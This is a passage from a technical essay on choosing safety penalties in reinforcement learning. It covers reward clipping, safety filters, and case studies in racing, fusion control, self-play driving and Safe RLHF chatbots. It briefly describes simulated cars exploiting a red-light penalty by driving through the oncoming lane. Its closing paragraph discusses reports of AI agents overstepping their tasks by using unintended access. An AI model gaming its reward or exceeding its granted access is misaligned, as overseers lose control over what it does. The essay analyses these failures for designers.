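Dividing all rewards by the same constant preserves their proportions, although SAC's temperature must then be divided by that constant too. Another common approach divides rewards by their running standard deviation and clips only extreme values, for instance at 10 standard deviations, which affects the penalties for rare disasters. If a penalty of P occurs once in 10,000 steps and the other rewards are small by comparison, the standard deviation is about P/100. The penalty is then about 100 standard deviations from zero, and clipping cuts it to about a tenth of its proper size, however large P is.

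Any algorithm can fail to distinguish severe harms from mild ones if its designer clips the rewards. Algorithms with a separate cost signal avoid reward clipping, but that signal may not distinguish between kinds of harm either. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, every unsafe step had a cost of 1, whether a car had left the road or hit another vehicle.

### Safety filters that hide the danger

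A safety filter, such as the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. While the filter is on, it can prevent all harm, but it may keep the actor from learning to act safely. Suppose a robot chooses a speed between 0 and 1, the filter caps it at 0.5, and the best speed is 0.3. The robot moves at 0.5 whether it chooses 0.6 or 1.0, so an accurate critic gives both choices the same value. An actor that starts at 1.0 therefore has no gradient to follow towards 0.3.

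Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. They compare two ways of adding a filter. If the filter is part of the environment, the critic learns values for the actor's proposed actions, and those values are flat in some directions outside the safe range. If the filter is the last layer of the policy, the critic evaluates only safe actions. The slope then disappears inside the filter, because a small change in an unsafe proposal may not change the action the robot carries out.

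A filter inside the policy always removes this part of the slope, whereas a filter in the environment removes it completely only if the critic is accurate. An inaccurate critic may have accidental slopes that move the actor in a useful direction. In tests with TD3 on four tasks, the filter in the environment usually gave better results, and several training runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge. A2C is less sensitive to where the filter goes. Its critic estimates the value of states instead of actions, and both designs then provably produce identical updates. A2C is still exposed to aliasing, because different unsafe actions can lead to the same reward and next state.

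The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed action and the one carried out. With a weight of 1 and a speed of 0.5 carried out, proposing 1.0 incurs a penalty of 0.25 and proposing 0.6 incurs 0.01. The penalty pushes the actor towards 0.5, and from there the task reward can lead it to 0.3. Markgraf and colleagues also developed a version for filters inside the policy, in which a separate critic estimates future penalties of this kind.

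When the filter was part of the policy, both this penalty critic and a simpler penalty applied directly to the actor improved TD3's performance in all four tasks. For A2C, a penalty helped greatly in balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, and slightly in managing a building's energy use. It made performance slightly worse in the fourth task, where the shortest path to the goal ran close to obstacles. With the filter in the environment, large penalty weights sometimes badly reduced performance on the pendulum, so adding a filter may not spare a designer from having to choose a safety penalty.

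## How builders of working systems set the penalty: racing, fusion, driving and chatbots

Engineers who build a working system have to decide what counts as harm and how much to subtract from the reward for it, whereas researchers who use a benchmark can adopt its cost limit. The engineers usually revise both decisions after seeing how the system behaves.

### Racing: between aggressive and timid

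In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that races against people in a PlayStation game. Every tenth of a second, the agent earns reward for the distance it has advanced along the track, plus a bonus if it has gained ground on a nearby opponent, and it loses the same amount if the opponent has gained on it. If it had no such bonus, an agent behind a fast opponent would learn to follow it and collect the progress reward without risking a crash, which is the racing equivalent of a refusing policy.

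The agent lost reward for leaving the track, hitting a wall or colliding with another car. Collisions were the hardest to penalise well. In real races, stewards use context to decide which driver to blame and punish. The agent received only a signal that two cars had touched. The researchers tried several formulas for estimating blame, but even as these became more accurate, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. For the final races, the researchers penalised every collision, whoever caused it, and added a penalty for running into the car in front. This added penalty grew with the square of the difference in speed.

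On the fastest track, the Circuit de la Sarthe, raising the penalty for all collisions made the agent "very timid". The researchers instead added a second penalty that applied only to unsporting collisions, such as sideswiping an opponent on a straight.

A small calculation shows why this can work. Suppose a careful pass gains 1 point and carries a 0.02 risk of contact that the opponent causes. A careless pass gains 1.3 points and carries the same risk, plus a 0.03 risk of contact that the agent causes. With a penalty on all contact, the careful pass is best only for penalties between 10 and 50, and above 50 the agent does better by not passing. With a penalty only on contact that the agent causes, the careful pass is best for any penalty above 10.

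Wurman and colleagues also removed parts of the collision penalties and ran ten team races on Sarthe with each version. The agents became notably more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. An agent that trained only against the game's built-in drivers also learned to be too aggressive, while one that trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive. A collision penalty that suits one set of opponents may therefore be wrong for another.

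The penalty for leaving the track did not slow the agent down. In solo laps on another track, agents trained with the penalty averaged 114.47 seconds and stayed within bounds on 98 percent of laps. Agents trained without it averaged 115.07 seconds and stayed within bounds on 90 percent.

The training algorithm was a version of SAC. The researchers ran into some of the problems with rare or large penalties described earlier. Some penalties grew with the square of the speed and could make the critic unstable, so the researchers limited the size of the critic's updates. Unlike reward clipping, this leaves the penalties unchanged. They also found that random sampling from the replay buffer often caused the agent to unlearn skills, so they kept separate stores for different racing situations and drew a fixed share of each training batch from each store. When the agent lost control of the car in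 a test on Sarthe, they used the moments just before as starting points for further training.

In July 2021, a team of four Sophy cars lost to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70, but it won the October rematch by 104 to 52. In the rematch's race on Sarthe, the Sophy cars received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. Between the two events, the researchers enlarged the network and changed the training, the opponents and some of the rewards, so the better result can't be credited to any one change.

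### Fusion: a threshold instead of a weight

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Higher pressure produces more fusion power but can trigger a tearing instability, in which the magnetic field lines break and reconnect. This can cause a disruption, an abrupt end to the run, and even a few disruptions could permanently damage a large reactor. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller for the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. The controller sets the power of the heating beams and part of the plasma's shape.

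They trained the controller with DDPG on a model of the plasma, itself a neural network that had learned from past experiments. The model predicts the pressure and the likelihood of a tearing instability 25 milliseconds ahead. If T is that likelihood, on a scale from 0 to 1, and k is a threshold, the reward is

the predicted pressure if T is below k, and k − T otherwise.

With k at 0.5 and a pressure of 2.3 on the researchers' scale, the reward is 2.3 when T is 0.49 and −0.01 when T is 0.51. At T = 0.9 it is still only −0.4, so most of the penalty is the loss of the pressure reward. The designer has to choose k but doesn't need a penalty weight, because extra pressure can't make up for the danger above the threshold. Reducing the risk further below k adds no reward, so the best policy may stay just under the threshold, much as constrained algorithms often settle at their cost limit.

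The researchers trained controllers with three thresholds and tested each in one run of the machine.

| Threshold k | What the controller did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Kept the estimated likelihood below 0.2 for the first 5 seconds | Instability at 5.5 seconds, then a disruption |
| 0.5 | Kept the likelihood just below 0.5 | Stable until the planned end |
| 0.7 | Raised the pressure harder at first, then stayed near 0.7 | Stable until the planned end |

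Only the most cautious of the three thresholds, 0.2, led to a disruption. The machine had a preset minimum for beam power, which the researchers had not included in training, and the controller often reduced the beams to that minimum. The model could forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, but by then the controller could not cut the power any further. The failure came from a difference between the training model and the machine, which a larger penalty for instability would not have corrected.

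The controller had learned to do what was rewarded, at least within the model. Seo and colleagues checked its choices in 1,000 plasma states drawn at random from past experiments. When the predicted likelihood was above 0.5, the controller lowered it in 98.6 percent of cases, and when it was below 0.5, the controller raised the pressure in 90.7 percent.

Under conventional control, a run that aimed for a pressure of 2.3 had ended in a disruption, and one that aimed for 1.7 had remained stable. The learned controller with a threshold of 0.5 also kept the plasma stable, at a higher pressure throughout than the stable conventional run. Seo and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They tested each threshold in only one run, so the results can't show that 0.5 is better than 0.7, or how often a threshold of 0.2 would fail.

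### Driving: one policy for many penalty weights

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) postpones the choice of penalty until after training. In its simulator, Gigaflow, one policy trained with PPO controls up to 150 road users on a shared map. Each road user gets its own random reward weights, which the policy receives as input, so it learns to drive cautiously with some weights and aggressively with others. The designer can then pick the weights for a test without retraining.

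| Event | Reward in training | Reward in the long test |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 | +1 |
| Collision, at speed v in metres per second | −(0 to 3) − 0.1v | −3 − 0.1v |
| Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) | −3 |
| Crossing the line at a red light | −(0 to 1) | −1 |
| Each comfort limit exceeded, per step | −(0 to 0.1) | −0.05 |

In the long test, 50 cars at a time drove with these weights that favoured safety. On average, a car covered more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before it hit anything or left the road. For comparison, the researchers cite about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. The simulated count includes even minor contact, but the test was much easier than real traffic. Every car used the same cautious policy, and the researchers removed the random disturbances they had applied to the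 cars' movements in training. They also gave each car a safety margin by making it appear 10 centimetres larger on every side to its own policy.

The penalties behind this result are modest. Suppose a car earns 4 points for completing a trip, one for each of three waypoints and one for the destination. A crash at 36 kilometres per hour subtracts 4, so a car that crashes after the second waypoint ends with −2. If a parked car scores 0 and we ignore the smaller reward terms, driving and parking are equally good when two trips in three end in such a crash. Knox and colleagues' formula converts this to one collision per route length. The trained cars crashed many thousands of times less often, because the best policy here, as in the audited driving tasks, is to drive without crashing.

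Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to 10 seconds in training instead of adjusting the penalty for running them. Their discount factor was 0.999 for each 0.3-second step, so a 10-second wait reduces the value of a later 1-point goal by about 0.03, and a one-minute wait reduces it by about 0.18. A driver with a small red-light penalty could therefore gain by running a long red light. The researchers report that the cars still waited at much longer red lights in other simulators.

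The researchers also dealt with the shortage of dangerous examples. Most driving is uneventful, so the critic predicts it well and there is little to learn from it. The algorithm discarded about 80 percent of the data, keeping the steps where the estimated advantage was furthest from zero. In a shorter training run without this filter, the policy scored clearly lower on one driving benchmark and failed to reach up to 5 percent of its goals in time. The trained critic gave low values to cars that were taking a corner too fast or closing rapidly on another vehicle. But the filter also depends on the critic, so it may discard steps that contain a hazard if that hazard has not yet caused any harm in the data.

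Sisask et al. tried a similar approach in 2026 on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with networks about a tenth the size and far less simulated driving. Because each car had its own penalty weights, they could compare different penalties within a single trained policy. Cars with a low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but above a weight of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, further increases made no difference. For collisions, the other driver's penalty mattered as well, because a cautious driver can't prevent every collision with a reckless one. In 49 percent of collisions, at least one of the two cars had a collision weight below 0.1, compared with 19 percent expected from random pairing.

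The policies Sisask et al. trained scored well below Gigaflow's on standard benchmarks, even with every penalty at its maximum. One cause was the red-light penalty, which applied only when a car crossed a line painted across its own lane. In about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. A larger penalty would make this manoeuvre more attractive. Sisask et al. suggest also penalising a car for driving through the intersection while the light is red. But as far as they could tell, Gigaflow modelled red lights in much the same way and produced very few violations, so the flaw in the penalty doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

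A designer who trains on many weights still has to choose their range, as *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) points out. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that drivers trained only against copies of themselves may behave unpredictably around people, so it adds a reward for driving the way people do.

### Chatbots: a cost model and a multiplier

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A single reward model combines helpfulness and harmlessness in one number, so nobody can see how much of one offsets the other.

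*Safe RLHF* (2023) trains one model on judgments of helpfulness to supply the reward and another on judgments of harm to supply the cost. It then uses PPO and a Lagrange multiplier to make the chatbot as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost within a limit. Both scores arrive only at the end of an answer, so the algorithm has to estimate which earlier words made the answer harmful. It estimates separate advantages for reward and cost.

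RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *Safe RLHF* puts half of this penalty in the reward and half in the cost. Each update divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, where λ is the multiplier on the cost, so the drift penalty keeps the same weight as λ changes. If the whole penalty were in the reward, its influence would shrink as λ rose.

The multiplier itself changes by a different rule from the one for the two-route robot. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that work with images as well as text, gives it as

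new ln λ = old ln λ + α × λ × (excess cost),

where α is a learning rate. Because the rule changes the logarithm of λ, the multiplier can never fall to zero. It also moves faster when it is already large. With α at 0.1 and an excess cost of 0.5, a λ of 0.1 rises by only 0.0005, while a λ of 10 jumps to about 16.5. A multiplier that has become small during a long harmless stretch would therefore recover slowly if the chatbot began giving harmful answers.

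Both methods estimate the excess cost from a moving average of the cost model's scores, so errors in the critic can't directly push λ the wrong way, though they could in some versions of SAC. Errors in the cost model are more serious, because if it gives a low score to some kind of harmful answer, those answers won't raise λ and training won't penalize the chatbot for them.

A limit on average cost also lets harmless answers make up for harmful ones. Suppose the limit is 0, and 99 answers score −1 while one dangerous answer scores +50. The average is −0.49, so the chatbot meets the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that address this weakness. HC-RLHF (2025) requires high confidence that the chatbot is safe, rather than a low average cost. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs.

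Other successors balance reward and cost differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem with supervised learning, so it needs no critic. The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged and adjusts the balance while the chatbot writes its answer, so a developer could change the balance without retraining.

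Language models that act as agents, for instance by operating software, often learn with GRPO, the critic-free algorithm from the gridworld experiments. Without a critic, GRPO makes no faulty estimates of danger, but it also carries no estimate from one group of episodes to the next. If harm occurs in 2 percent of episodes, a group of four has a 92 percent chance of containing no harm, and a penalty of any size then has no effect on that update.

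The usual form of GRPO also divides each episode's score by the spread of scores within its group. Suppose a group contains four episodes that do equally well at the task, but one causes harm. The harmful episode then has an advantage of about −1.7 and the others about +0.6, whether the penalty was 1 or 1,000. As with reward clipping, this removes the difference between mild and severe harm. A designer could avoid this by scaling reward and cost separately and applying the penalty weight afterwards.

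### Why working systems are weak evidence about causes

If a system works, its penalty was good enough in combination with everything else its builders did, but it may still have been close to too small or too large. The two-route robot takes the detour whether the penalty is 17 or 240, so someone who saw only the finished robot could not tell which of the two had been used.

Gran Turismo Sophy's behaviour on the track also reflects a long selection process, so it is not typical of what its reward function would produce. Wurman and colleagues saved thousands of policies, filtered them by lap times and collisions, and let a committee and test drivers choose among the best. For the crowded start at Sarthe, they tried many variations of the reward function and settled on two policies, one for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one for the rest.

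Nature's *Peer Review File* for the Sophy paper records similar doubts about the first draft. One referee objected that the builders had used human expertise almost everywhere, from the reward function to the choice of the final policy. Another thought the selection process was crucial to the system's success. This referee also asked for more training runs, saying that three seeds were too few to support the paper's conclusions. The published version uses five seeds for its solo-lap comparisons.

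The four projects also differ in how directly they tested the safety term. The Sophy team removed collision penalties and measured the effect, which is good evidence that those penalties reduced aggression in that game. Seo and colleagues compared three thresholds but ran each only once. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used a single set of weights in their long test, so its incident rate can't be used to tell how the cars would have driven with a collision weight of 1 instead of 3. The breakdown by Sisask et al. is more informative about that, although it comes from a weaker driver.

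Builders also have less reason to write about penalties that never led to a working system, so published examples probably make choosing a penalty look easier than it is. Even builders who succeed may not report the weights they rejected, and sometimes other details of the reward function, as Knox and colleagues found in their audit.

The same caution applies to public reports of AI agents that overstep their tasks, such as by using access that nobody meant to give them. These reports usually omit how the agent was trained. The developer may have set the penalty too low or never penalised that kind of action. The penalty may also have been large enough, but training contained too few examples for the agent to learn from, or the agent met a situation unlike any in training. To show that a small penalty was to blame, an investigator would need the reward function and evidence that overstepping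 scored higher under it than staying within the task. Retraining the agent with only the penalty changed would be a stronger test.
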